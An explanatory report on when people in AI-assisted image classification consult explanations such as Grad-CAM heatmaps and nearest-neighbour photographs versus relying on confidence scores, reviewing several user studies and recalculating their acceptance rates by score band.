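# When people consult explanations and when they rely on confidence scores in AI-assisted image classification

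## What the user sees and what counts as consulting it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. In AI-assisted image classification, the program proposes a label and a person makes the final decision. The screen often also shows a confidence score, which is a number that expresses how strongly the classifier favours its label, and an explanation, which is usually a picture meant to show what the classifier based the label on. Designers add explanations hoping that people will catch more of the classifier's mistakes. People have to look at the explanations for this to work, but researchers know much more about the answers people give than about where they look before answering.

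One screen in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) shows a photograph of a bee eater, the classifier's label "lorikeet" (a kind of parrot) and a score of 20%. Depending on the group, the user also sees a heatmap of the photograph, three photographs of lorikeets, or nothing more. The user must say whether the label is correct. It is wrong because the researchers had altered the photograph's pixels very slightly to make the classifier err, which makes the photograph an adversarial image.

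Someone who knows bee eaters needs only the photograph to see that the label is wrong. The score shows that the classifier favors "lorikeet" over its other 999 categories, but only weakly, and doesn't indicate what else the bird might be. The heatmap covers the bird, which shows that the classifier responded to the animal and not to the background, but that would probably be just as true if the label were right. The three lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee eaters lack, so a user unfamiliar with both birds can compare the plumage and reject the label. Users in every group had already seen some lorikeets, because a dictionary definition and three sample photographs of the predicted category came before each question. The explanation adds photographs chosen for their resemblance to this bird and shows them while the user decides.

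### The confidence score

Most classifiers finish by computing one number for each category, called a logit, which is higher the more the image supports that category. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive fractions that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier with three categories might produce logits of 2 for lorikeet, 1 for bee eater and 0 for jay. The exponentials of these are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The interface shows the user the largest, as "lorikeet, 66.5%".

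Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The score therefore measures a label's strength relative to the others on the list. A photograph of a teapot would also yield three percentages that add up to 100. With a thousand categories, a top score of 20% may be far ahead of every other score or just ahead of one at 19%, and a user who sees only the top label and its score cannot tell which.

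Some classifiers produce their score by a vote. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested one that compares a new photograph with all the training photographs, keeps the 20 most similar and takes the most common label among them. The score is the share of the 20 that carry that label. Participants saw two votes out of 20 as 10%, in the same format as a softmax score. A label can win with two votes only if no other label has more than two, so the 20 photographs must come from at least ten categories, but the 10% figure does not show this disagreement.

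Whether a user should act on a score depends on its calibration, the match between scores and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the score. Of 100 labels given at 80%, 80 should be right. To measure the departure from this ideal, researchers sort predictions into bins by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a classifier gives 100 labels at around 90%, of which 70 are right, and 100 at around 60%, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 20 points and 0, and the expected calibration error is 10 points.

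Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of 2017 gave scores well above their accuracy, whereas a small network of an older design did not. We can't infer from this whether any particular classifier today is overconfident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, changes the score without changing the label. It divides all the logits by a single number, chosen on held-out data. Halving the logits in the three-category example gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and the score for lorikeet falls from 66.5% to 50.6%. The classifier is as accurate as before, but a user who accepts only labels that score above 60% would now reject this one.

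Calibration is also a property of a set of images, not of a single image. Earlier work cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration deteriorates when the images differ from those used in training. The way experiments select images creates a further mismatch. In the 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues drew 300 correctly labelled and 300 wrongly labelled images for each classifier, although their standard softmax classifier is right on about 83% of the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection with a thousand categories. Even if its scores were perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs, labels with a score of 80% would be right only about 45% of the time in such a balanced test. A participant who took the scores at face value would therefore do badly, even though that is a reasonable way to use them.

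### The heatmap

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a heatmap laid over the input image to mark the pixels that mattered for the label. The bee eater screen used Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed for convolutional networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016). These networks pass an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a coarse grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where its pattern appears. In the last of these layers, the patterns tend to correspond to parts of objects, and the grid still shows roughly where they are in the image.

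Grad-CAM starts from the logit of the predicted label, $y^c$, before softmax. It computes the gradient of this logit with respect to every cell of every feature map, that is, how much the logit would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the $Z$ cells of feature map $A^k$ gives one weight for the whole map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

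The method then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces every negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with values 4 and 3 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and appears in a warm color. A cell with values 0 and 5 gets −1.0, which becomes 0. The grid is small, 14 by 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, and software stretches it over the photograph, so the result is a soft blob rather than an outline.

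The last step gives regions that counted against "lorikeet" the same blank colour as regions that did not matter, so a user checking the label cannot tell them apart. Grad-CAM can produce a map for "bee eater" too, and comparing the two maps might be informative, but the screen shows only the map for the label under review. The map also does not show how far the score would fall if a highlighted region were missing.

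### The similar photographs

A nearest-neighbour explanation consists of a few training images that resemble the input by the classifier's own measure. The network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, its features, and the distance between two lists stands for the dissimilarity of two photographs. In the lorikeet experiment Nguyen and colleagues used ordinary straight-line distance,

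$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i \left( f_i(x) - f_i(x') \right)^2}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the $i$-th feature of photograph $x$. The voting classifier of 2022 used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists and so ignores their overall size. The feature lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) lie 5 apart in a straight line, but their cosine distance is zero.

For the lorikeet screen, the system searched only the training photographs of the predicted category and displayed the three closest to the input. It could not have returned a bee eater, whatever the input was, so the fact that all three are lorikeets is no evidence that the input is one. The evidence is in how well or badly the three photographs match the input. *PCNN* (2023) lists several earlier user studies that also showed examples only from the top label.

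The softmax classifier chose its label before the interface fetched the lorikeet photographs, so they are a post-hoc explanation and played no part in the decision. In the voting classifier, the neighbours determine the label. Users there saw up to five of the photographs that had voted for the winning label. At a score of 10%, only two had voted for it, and the interface hid the 18 that carried other labels. Fewer than five photographs on the screen therefore means a score below 25%, so a user could gauge the classifier's confidence from the number of photographs without reading the score. A researcher could easily mistake this for ignoring the score.

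### Accepting and rejecting

On these screens, the user decides whether the AI's label is correct. This is the accept-or-reject task, which *PCNN* calls the distinction task. It replaces a choice among a thousand categories with a yes or a no, which suits people who have never heard of most of the categories. The user can err by accepting a wrong label (overreliance) or rejecting a correct one (underreliance).

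Overall accuracy counts accepting a wrong label (overreliance) and rejecting a correct one (underreliance) as the same error. If the classifier is right on half the images in a test, a user who accepts every label and a user who rejects every label both score 50%. Researchers who want to know how an explanation affected users therefore need to measure accuracy separately on the classifier's correct labels and its wrong ones.

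Both terms describe only the user's answer. A user who compares the plumage of the three lorikeets, misjudges it and accepts the wrong label has overrelied, and so has one who glances at the label and clicks "yes". Their answers look identical in the data.

### Shown, looked at, used, helped

In this report, a user consults an item if they look at it or open it before deciding, whether or not it changes their decision. Studies of explanations often fail to distinguish this from whether the interface displayed the item, whether the item changed the user's answer, and whether the new answer was better.

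Users may not look at everything they are shown. In pilot sessions for *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants given too many example images tended to look at a random subset of them, so the researchers settled on 12 per question. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers had implicitly assumed that participants would look at every explanation with equal care, and they noticed the problem only afterward. If some participants skip the explanation, the average effect of having one is calculated over both people who read it and people who did not.

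Looking at an explanation does not necessarily change the user's decision either. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study of work rosters rather than images, participants spent significantly more time looking at the explanation area when the AI's advice came with explanations. The number of suggestions they accepted did not change significantly, nor did their confidence in their decisions, though these null results cannot rule out a small effect. The extra looking did take attention away from the shift plan they had to decide on, which the acceptance figures alone would not have shown.

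People can also use an explanation and gain little from it. Participants in the 2020 saliency map study predicted whether a classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Those who saw heatmaps on the example images named more features that a heatmap can highlight, such as legs and outline, so they had evidently used the maps. Their predictions were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% without maps. But across all groups, predictions were worse than chance for images the classifier had failed on.

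### What each measure can establish

Researchers can use interviews and questionnaires to learn what people wanted from an explanation and why they believe they consulted it, which no instrument records. Kim and Watkins (2022) took this approach with 20 users of Merlin, a phone application that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of software that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings, one participant wrote that explanations helped "for arousals where I wasn't quite sure". This is direct testimony that people consult explanations when in doubt, but it summarizes many decisions from memory. A person who consulted the explanation on every recording might remember only the occasions when it mattered.

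Users' reports that an explanation helped them need to be checked against their performance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and once more after seeing an explanation. After the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but accuracy did not improve. Different measures can also favour different explanations. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of heatmap with 166 participants and found no difference in trust or satisfaction. Participants performed the task best with Grad-CAM, while Guided Backpropagation scored best on mathematical metrics.

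Staged designs like the three-step experiment are good at showing that an answer changed, because they record it before and after. But the experimenter fixes the order in which people see the information, so these designs can't show what order people would have chosen on their own.

In a click-to-reveal design, users choose whether to see the explanation. The interface hides it behind a button and logs the time of every press, so the researcher knows for each image whether the user opened the explanation and whether they did so before answering. Combined with the confidence scores, the log could show directly whether people open explanations more often at 20% confidence than at 95%. However, users may open an explanation without reading it. Pressing a button also takes more effort than glancing, so users may open explanations less often than they would have looked at ones already on the screen.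 If the score is visible from the start, the log also doesn't show whether the user read it before pressing the button.

Eye tracking records where people look and in what order, and it is the only one of these measures that captures the order of inspection on an ordinary screen with everything in view. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), participants chose between two images, and their gaze switched between them more often when they were less confident. Using the rate of switching, the researchers could tell confident from less confident decisions 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The participants had no scores or explanations to consult, so the study shows what eye tracking can detect but not when people want an explanation. Gaze is also limited as evidence because people can look at a heatmap without understanding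 it. Participants who have to install tracking software also know that someone is watching where they look, a problem that *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* raises but does not solve.

Response times are easy to collect, and the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues reports the average time per image for each kind of explanation. Longer times on screens with explanations could mean that people read them, but could equally mean that people hesitated over a cluttered screen. Comparing the time for each image with its confidence score would be more informative than comparing group averages. If users took longer only when scores were low, that would at least suggest that they had seen the score before taking the extra time.

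By far the most common evidence that users consulted an explanation is a difference in accuracy between groups. In the experiment with the lorikeet screen, users who saw three neighbours were right on about 76% of the ImageNet photographs, compared with about 72% for users who saw only the confidence score. The table gives four hypothetical patterns of behaviour that would each produce this four-point difference, assuming users would get 72 of 100 images right without the neighbours.

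| What users do | Images on which they look at the neighbours | Effect on their answers | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All study the neighbours first and read the score afterwards | 100 of 100 | 4 errors corrected | 76% |
| All read the score first and look at the neighbours only for the 20 lowest scores | 20 of 100 | 4 errors corrected | 76% |
| All read the score first and then always look at the neighbours | 100 of 100 | 12 errors corrected, 8 right answers spoiled | 76% |
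| One user in five always looks, the others never do | 100 of 100 for a fifth of users, none for the rest | 20 errors corrected for each user who looks | 76% |

In the second row, people read the score first and consult the explanation only if they are still in doubt. The first row is the opposite strategy, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both, even though they would call for different designs. If the second row were true, a designer could hide the neighbours at high scores without any loss, whereas if the fourth were true, hiding them would be a loss only for the few people who used them. Splitting accuracy by score helps somewhat, because under the second row we would expect a gain only at low scores. But people who look at the neighbours every time would show the same gain if the neighbours happened to be informative only on low-score images.

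Comparisons between groups can also mislead when the groups see different images. In the 2022 study, each group worked with a different classifier, and therefore with different photographs and different AI mistakes. Users of the softmax classifier, who were shown no explanation, were the most accurate on ImageNet, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for users of the voting classifier, who were shown its neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues note that the differences in images and AI decisions may have contributed to this result. Some of the gap could therefore have arisen whether or not users looked at the neighbours.

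## How far decisions follow the score, and what a picture adds

The 2021 experiment with the lorikeet screen avoids the problem of unequal images because Nguyen and colleagues used the same classifier for every group and drew every group's images from the same pool. Differences between groups therefore come from the screens or from chance. Their appendix also reports accuracy separately for images with low, middling and high confidence scores. We can use these figures to calculate how often people accepted labels at each score, and at which scores an explanation helped.

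### How the experiment worked

The classifier was ResNet-34, a convolutional network that labels about 73% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. In total, 320 lay users took part online. Of these, 161 judged ImageNet labels and 159 judged labels from Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. Everyone saw the image, the label and the score, and each user worked with one of five screens throughout:

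- The confidence-only screen had nothing more.
- The Grad-CAM screen added the saliency map described earlier.
- The Extremal Perturbation screen added a map made by searching for the small part of the image that gives the label its highest score. The researchers ran the search for parts covering 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image and added the results together.
- A fourth screen added a heatmap from a separate program, PoolNet, which marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph and takes no account of ResNet-34.
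- The last screen added the three nearest neighbours from the predicted category.

The PoolNet heatmap served as a control. If people do as well with it as with Grad-CAM, then Grad-CAM's information about the classifier is probably not what helps them.

The instructions introduced the AI as a robot called Sam, who might be "30% confident" that a photograph showed a labrador retriever. Users answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 questions without it. Ten of the 40 were hidden attention checks with obvious answers. The researchers kept ImageNet users only if they got all ten right, and dog users only if they got at least eight right. They then analysed the remaining users' answers to the other 30 questions.

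Each image pool contained 150 photographs that ResNet-34 had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled wrongly and 150 adversarial images, which it had also labelled wrongly. For the unaltered photographs, the researchers took 50 correctly labelled and 50 wrongly labelled images from each of three score ranges: below 30%, 40% to 60%, and 80% or more.

As a result, a label at 90% was no more likely to be right than one at 20%. A user who accepted every label above some cut-off between these bands would have been right on exactly half of the unaltered photographs. On ImageNet's ordinary test photographs, a cut-off of 55% gives the right decision 80.8% of the time. Nobody told the users that the score no longer indicated whether a label was right, and they got no feedback during the test that could have shown them.

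### Accuracy on the five screens

The accuracy figures below cover all the images. The acceptance figures cover only the unaltered photographs, where half the labels were right.

| Added to the image, label and score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs | Labels accepted, ImageNet | Labels accepted, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (confidence-only) | 72.4% | 61.7% | 62.3% | 66.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 64.3% | 69.1% |
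| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 63.0% | 73.3% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% | 63.6% | 73.4% |

On ImageNet, users shown neighbours were significantly more accurate than users shown Grad-CAM or the PoolNet heatmap. They were also 3.6 points more accurate than the confidence-only group, but Nguyen and colleagues do not list this difference as significant. It is borderline, at about twice the standard error implied by the published spread between users.

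When judging dogs, users with neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than the confidence-only group. Two thirds of the labels in each pool were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, and no group judging dogs did that well. The neighbours made people more likely to accept dog labels but no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. On the unaltered photographs, the share of correct labels they accepted rose from 75% to 80%, and the share of wrong labels they accepted rose from 58% to 67%.

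Results on the adversarial images followed the same pattern. On ImageNet, users shown neighbours rejected 75% of the false labels, about four points more than the confidence-only group. On dogs, the confidence-only group did best. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the false label was often a breed that looks almost identical to the true one, such as Shetland sheepdog for a collie. Three photographs of Shetland sheepdogs then seem to confirm the wrong label.

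The classifier was wrong far more often than usual in this test, so the researchers also estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs by weighting each type of image by how often it occurs. On dogs, users with neighbours then have the highest accuracy, at 82.9%. A score cut-off alone gets 81.1%, and users with only a score or with a heatmap fall below that. The ranking changes because about 71% of ordinary dog photographs have a correct label with a high score. Users with neighbours accepted 97.5% of such labels, compared with 86.7% for the confidence-only group, and this difference alone adds 0.71 × 10.8, or about 7.7 points, to their overall accuracy. Neighbours might therefore suit someone who wants help with routine photographs, but they are a poor choice for someone worried about catching the classifier's mistakes on dogs.

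Users did about as well with the control heatmap, PoolNet's, as with the real saliency maps, and on ImageNet the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly in accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, users shown any of the three beat the score cut-off by an estimated margin of roughly 6 to 8 points, compared with 4 points for those shown only confidence scores. If that advantage is real, users did not need information about the classifier to get it, and a heatmap that directs attention to the main object may be enough.

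On unaltered dog photographs, PoolNet users caught the most errors (46%) but also accepted the fewest correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues think the poor quality of PoolNet's heatmaps led people to reject the labels, but nobody recorded users' reasons.

An irrelevant heatmap can also do harm. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes experiments in which 1,150 participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who trained with heatmaps unrelated to the classifier predicted its decisions less well than those who trained with no explanation. Such heatmaps mislead someone trying to learn how the classifier works, though a user checking a label can still benefit from a closer look at the bird.

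### Acceptance at each score

Nguyen and colleagues grouped their photographs by difficulty. Their "easy" group combines correct labels with high scores and wrong labels with low scores, and their "hard" group is the reverse. The table below regroups the accuracies from their appendix by score, a calculation they do not report. For wrong labels, the acceptance rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

| Labels accepted | Score below 30% | Score 40% to 60% | Score 80% or more |
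|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence-only, correct labels | 76% | 89% | 92% |
| ImageNet, confidence-only, wrong labels | 21% | 41% | 57% |
| ImageNet, neighbours, correct labels | 84% | 87% | 97% |
| ImageNet, neighbours, wrong labels | 11% | 45% | 55% |
| Dogs, confidence-only, correct labels | 64% | 74% | 87% |
| Dogs, confidence-only, wrong labels | 33% | 67% | 74% |
| Dogs, neighbours, correct labels | 60% | 77% | 97% |
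| Dogs, neighbours, wrong labels | 44% | 75% | 81% |

In the confidence-only condition, people accept both right and wrong labels more often as the score rises. Acceptance of wrong labels rises from 21% to 57% for ImageNet and from 33% to 74% for dogs. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 answers, so its standard error is at most about five points, and rises this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

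However, users considered more than the score. In the lowest band on ImageNet, they accepted 76% of the correct labels and only 21% of the wrong ones. Since scores within a band are similar, most of that difference must come from the photograph and what users knew about the category. At high scores, the difference was 35 points. On dogs with middling scores, it was only 7 points, so these users could barely tell right labels from wrong ones.

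The rise in acceptance doesn't prove that people were responding to the score. A classifier tends to give a wrong label a high score when the photograph looks like that category, and such a label would fool many people even without a score. Correct labels with low scores often belong to photographs in which the object is partly hidden or looks unusual, which people also find hard to classify.

Some of the labels counted as wrong may have been correct. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the ImageNet photographs with middling confidence scores that users misjudged when shown neighbours, and found that about 63% had a debatable official label. In one, a spider fills the picture and the classifier labelled it "spider", but the official label is "spider web".

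### What the neighbours added at each score

Within each confidence band, we can see where the neighbours helped by comparing the two groups on the average of their accuracy on correct labels and their accuracy on wrong labels. Users can't raise this average simply by accepting more or fewer labels. For ImageNet labels with confidence below 30%, the confidence-only group was right on 75.51% of the correct labels and 78.64% of the wrong ones, an average of 77.1%. The group with neighbours was right on 83.93% and 88.60%, an average of 86.3%, which is 9.2 points higher.

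| Images and score | Confidence-only | With neighbours | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, below 30% | 77.1% | 86.3% | +9.2 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 40% to 60% | 74.0% | 70.9% | −3.1 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, 80% or more | 67.7% | 70.7% | +3.0 | 3.8 |
| Dogs, below 30% | 65.7% | 58.2% | −7.5 | 4.7 |
| Dogs, 40% to 60% | 53.4% | 50.7% | −2.7 | 4.2 |
| Dogs, 80% or more | 56.3% | 58.1% | +1.8 | 3.3 |

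The standard errors rest on the number of answers in each cell, which the percentages reveal: 75.51%, for example, is 74 out of 98. Each difference combines four cells, so its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{2} \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \frac{p_c (1 - p_c)}{n_c}}$$

where $p_c$ is the accuracy in a cell and $n_c$ the number of answers. The formula treats every answer as independent. In fact each user contributed many answers, so the true errors could be larger.

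Only the gain on low-scoring ImageNet labels is more than twice its standard error, and if neighbours made no difference anywhere, at least one of the six comparisons would still look this strong about 8% of the time. The gain at low scores is only 6 points larger than the gain at high scores, with a standard error of about 5 on that difference. The data suggest but don't establish that neighbours help most on ImageNet when the score is low, and the tendency is the opposite for dogs.

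Grad-CAM shows no such pattern on ImageNet. The same calculation gives gains of 1 to 1.5 points in all three bands, which could easily be due to chance.

The gain at low scores on ImageNet looks like better judgement, because users who saw neighbours accepted more of the correct labels and fewer of the wrong ones. It does not show that people consulted the neighbours only when the score was low, because the neighbours were probably more informative at low scores. Nguyen and colleagues observe that when the classifier mislabels an image with a low score, the nearest examples of the predicted category often look plainly different from it. For example, the classifier called an African chameleon a "walking stick", and the neighbours made the difference obvious. When a correct label has a low score, the neighbours may show the object more clearly or in a similar scene. One photograph labelled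 "caldron" (a very large pot) contained several objects, and one of its neighbours showed a very similar scene.

### Familiar categories and machine-learning researchers

Users may be in doubt because the score is low or because they don't know the category. Before each question, they said whether they knew the category. On ImageNet, the confidence-only group was right 73.1% of the time on categories they knew and 69.9% on those they didn't. The group with neighbours was right 76.5% and 74.3% of the time, so it led by 3.4 points on familiar categories and 4.4 points on unfamiliar ones. These leads are too close to suggest that neighbours were more useful when the category was unfamiliar, but with fewer than 200 answers per group on unfamiliar categories, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

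Claiming to know a dog's breed made almost no difference to accuracy. Users who saw only confidence scores were right 61.9% of the time on breeds they said they knew and 61.6% on the others. People can evidently recognise a breed's name without being able to tell the breed from a similar one. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure real expertise with dogs, and they acknowledge that the value of explanations for dog experts remains unknown.

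The researchers then repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five used Grad-CAM and averaged 68.0%, while six used neighbours and averaged 76.7%. The neighbour group did better on unaltered photographs (78.5% against 67.3%) and adversarial ones (73.4% against 69.6%). With so few people, the 8.7-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so it supports the lay result but adds little certainty.

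These researchers understood how the explanations worked, yet they did no better than lay users, who averaged 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with neighbours. A person can know what a saliency map measures and still not know whether the animal in the picture is a bee eater. None of the researchers used the confidence-only screen, so their results do not show whether either explanation helped them.

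### What happens when the score is hidden

Every user in the 2021 experiment saw the score, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared decisions made with and without a score in a study of 72 people, using tables of personal data instead of images. Participants read a person's age, occupation and six other details from the 1994 US census and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

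Participants first made their own prediction. Half of them then saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was correct on similar people. In both halves, some participants also saw the AI's prediction, while others did not see it before deciding whether to let the AI answer. Everyone chose either their own answer or the AI's as their final answer, earning five cents if it was correct and losing two if it was wrong. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, having checked that the model's stated confidence closely matched its accuracy.

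People who weren't shown the AI's confidence score chose its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the score led people to choose the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, made little difference between 60% and 80%, and seemed to make them rely on the AI slightly less below 60%. The same pattern appeared among participants who could not see the AI's prediction. Since only the display differed between the groups, seeing the score must have changed people's decisions.

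Accuracy did not improve significantly, although the scores were reliable and people followed them. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for people and the AI. When the AI's confidence was low, participants' own answers were no better than the AI's. When its confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so there were few answers to correct.

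In a second experiment, nine people saw an explanation instead of the score. It was a chart whose bars showed how far each detail pushed the prediction towards a high or a low income. The researchers had hoped that short or conflicting bars would alert people to an uncertain prediction. But these participants followed the AI about equally often at all confidence levels, much like the group that saw neither a score nor an explanation. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect. None of them saw the score too, so the experiment can't show whether people with a score would still use the chart.

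Zhang and colleagues' results make it more plausible that the score caused part of the rise in acceptance in the 2021 image data. The results can't show how large that part was, because a table of census details gives people much less to judge for themselves than a photograph does. Participants in Zhang's study also committed to an answer before they saw the score, whereas the image users saw everything together.

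The value of the pictures is also uncertain in the 2021 data, because even the confidence-only group saw three sample photographs before each question. The researchers picked these at random from photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly with a score of at least 90%, so they were probably typical examples. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding three more examples, chosen for their resemblance to the image. A comparison with a group that saw no examples might have shown a larger benefit.

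### When people judge by the label

People may also ignore a saliency map because they can already get what they need from the label. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and saliency maps, but no confidence scores, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was to sell. They also gave a reason, usually chosen from a list.

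Testers who saw the two better-received kinds of saliency map gave the normally working model a median rating of 4. The researchers had deliberately broken other models, for instance by training one on random labels and resetting the final layer of another. Testers firmly rejected these models. Most said they did so because the predicted labels were wrong, and few mentioned the maps. These reasons are self-reported, since nobody tracked what the testers looked at.

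One faulty model was harder to catch. Its makers had given every breed its own background in the training photographs, such as snow for Great Pyrenees, so the model had learned to recognise the background. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so its labels were presumably mostly right, and only the maps could expose the fault. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, and the median rating fell to 2 with two of the three kinds of map. With the third kind it stayed at 3, the same as for the normal model, and some testers still recommended the faulty model. So people did take the maps into account when the labels didn't reveal the fault, but with less conviction than when they could see a wrong label.

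Adebayo and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the task. The testers had received a guide to the ten breeds, and breeds such as the chihuahua and the Saint Bernard are easy to tell apart. People who can't judge the labels themselves might rely on the maps more, or might trust the labels. The testers were also judging a whole model, whereas users in an accept-or-reject task judge one label at a time and have much less evidence when they can't check that label.

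### Later evidence

None of these experiments appears to have been directly replicated in 2025 or 2026. The 2021 findings on images are therefore still based on one older classifier and on participants tested before AI assistants were in everyday use. More recent studies have tested parts of the same question on other tasks.

The closest parallel is a medical imaging study, *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), in which participants judged whether software had correctly aligned an X-ray image with a three-dimensional scan. Their accuracy, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, was 55% without AI, 71% with the AI's verdict and 68% with the verdict and an explanation. They still rated the version with explanations as more helpful. As in the dog experiment, most of the benefit came from the AI's answer, and people often failed to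 overrule it when it was wrong. Adding an explanation also did not help in the three-step experiment of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where accuracy was 49.8% with the AI's answer alone and 48.8% with both.

That study also measured how confident people were before they saw the AI's answer. For each additional point on the confidence scale, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. Researchers who record only the AI's score will miss this effect.

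Recent evidence is mixed on whether people follow the score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and its influence varied considerably with the quality of the explanation. This result may differ from the one on census data because explanations in words, unlike heatmaps, can give reasons for an answer. Still, the strong effect in Zhang's experiment may not carry over to every task.

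An experiment could separate the effect of the score from that of the image's plausibility by assigning scores independently of what people see. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's scores were generated artificially and participants had nothing else from which to judge whether it was right. One condition reversed the usual relationship, so that the AI was more often right when its confidence was low. Assigning scores independently to real photographs, so that some users see a wrong label at 20% and others see the same label at 90%, would show how much of the rise from 21% to 57% is due to the score.

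Some newer studies still present the score and the picture together. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants diagnose a radiograph on their own, then see the AI's diagnosis, its score and a Grad-CAM map all at once. The researchers can see whether people changed their minds but not which of the three changed them. The score is also on an unusual scale, $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the model's output probability. An output of 0.9 appears as 80%, and an output of 0.6 as 20%. Someone who uses the score to decide whether to look at the map would treat these cases differently if the screen showed 90% and 60%.

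## When users turn to the explanation

People who read the score first and consult the explanation only if they are still in doubt are following a confidence-first strategy. As a procedure, it looks like this:

1. Read the label and the score.
2. Compare them with your own impression of the image.
3. If you are sure of the answer, accept or reject the label and move on.
4. Otherwise, consult the explanation and then decide.

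Whether users consult the explanation depends on why they are unsure. The score may be low, they may doubt their own reading of the image, or the label may conflict with their impression. These often occur together, but not always. A birdwatcher who sees a bee eater labelled "lorikeet, 20%" disagrees with a low-scoring label, but she has no doubt about the bird and can reject the label at once. If the same label had a score of 95%, she might want to see why the score was so high. Someone who knows neither bird starts out unsure, and a score of 95% may remove that doubt even though the label is wrong.

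The reason users consult an explanation matters for interface design. If an interface offered explanations only below a certain confidence score, the birdwatcher would have had none to consult when she found an error the model had scored at 95%.

*Why not both?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants predicted incomes from census records. To vary human and model confidence separately, the researchers selected 56 records, 14 for each combination of high or low human confidence and high or low model confidence. Model probabilities below 65% counted as low and those above 80% as high. Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the model's prediction and answered again. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also saw its probability. A third saw both of these and the model's success rate for each income class, and a fourth saw all of this plus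 an explanation of which details had mattered most.

In three of the four groups, accuracy rose mainly on records where people were unsure and the model's confidence was high. People in doubt could follow a high-confidence prediction without studying the reasons for it. There was no comparable gain when people were unsure and the model's confidence was low, which is when people using the confidence-first strategy turn to the explanation. The explanations did improve people's understanding of the model, but they appeared automatically, so the experiment can't show who looked at them. A ranking of census details may also help less than a set of similar photographs.

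### When looking is worth the effort

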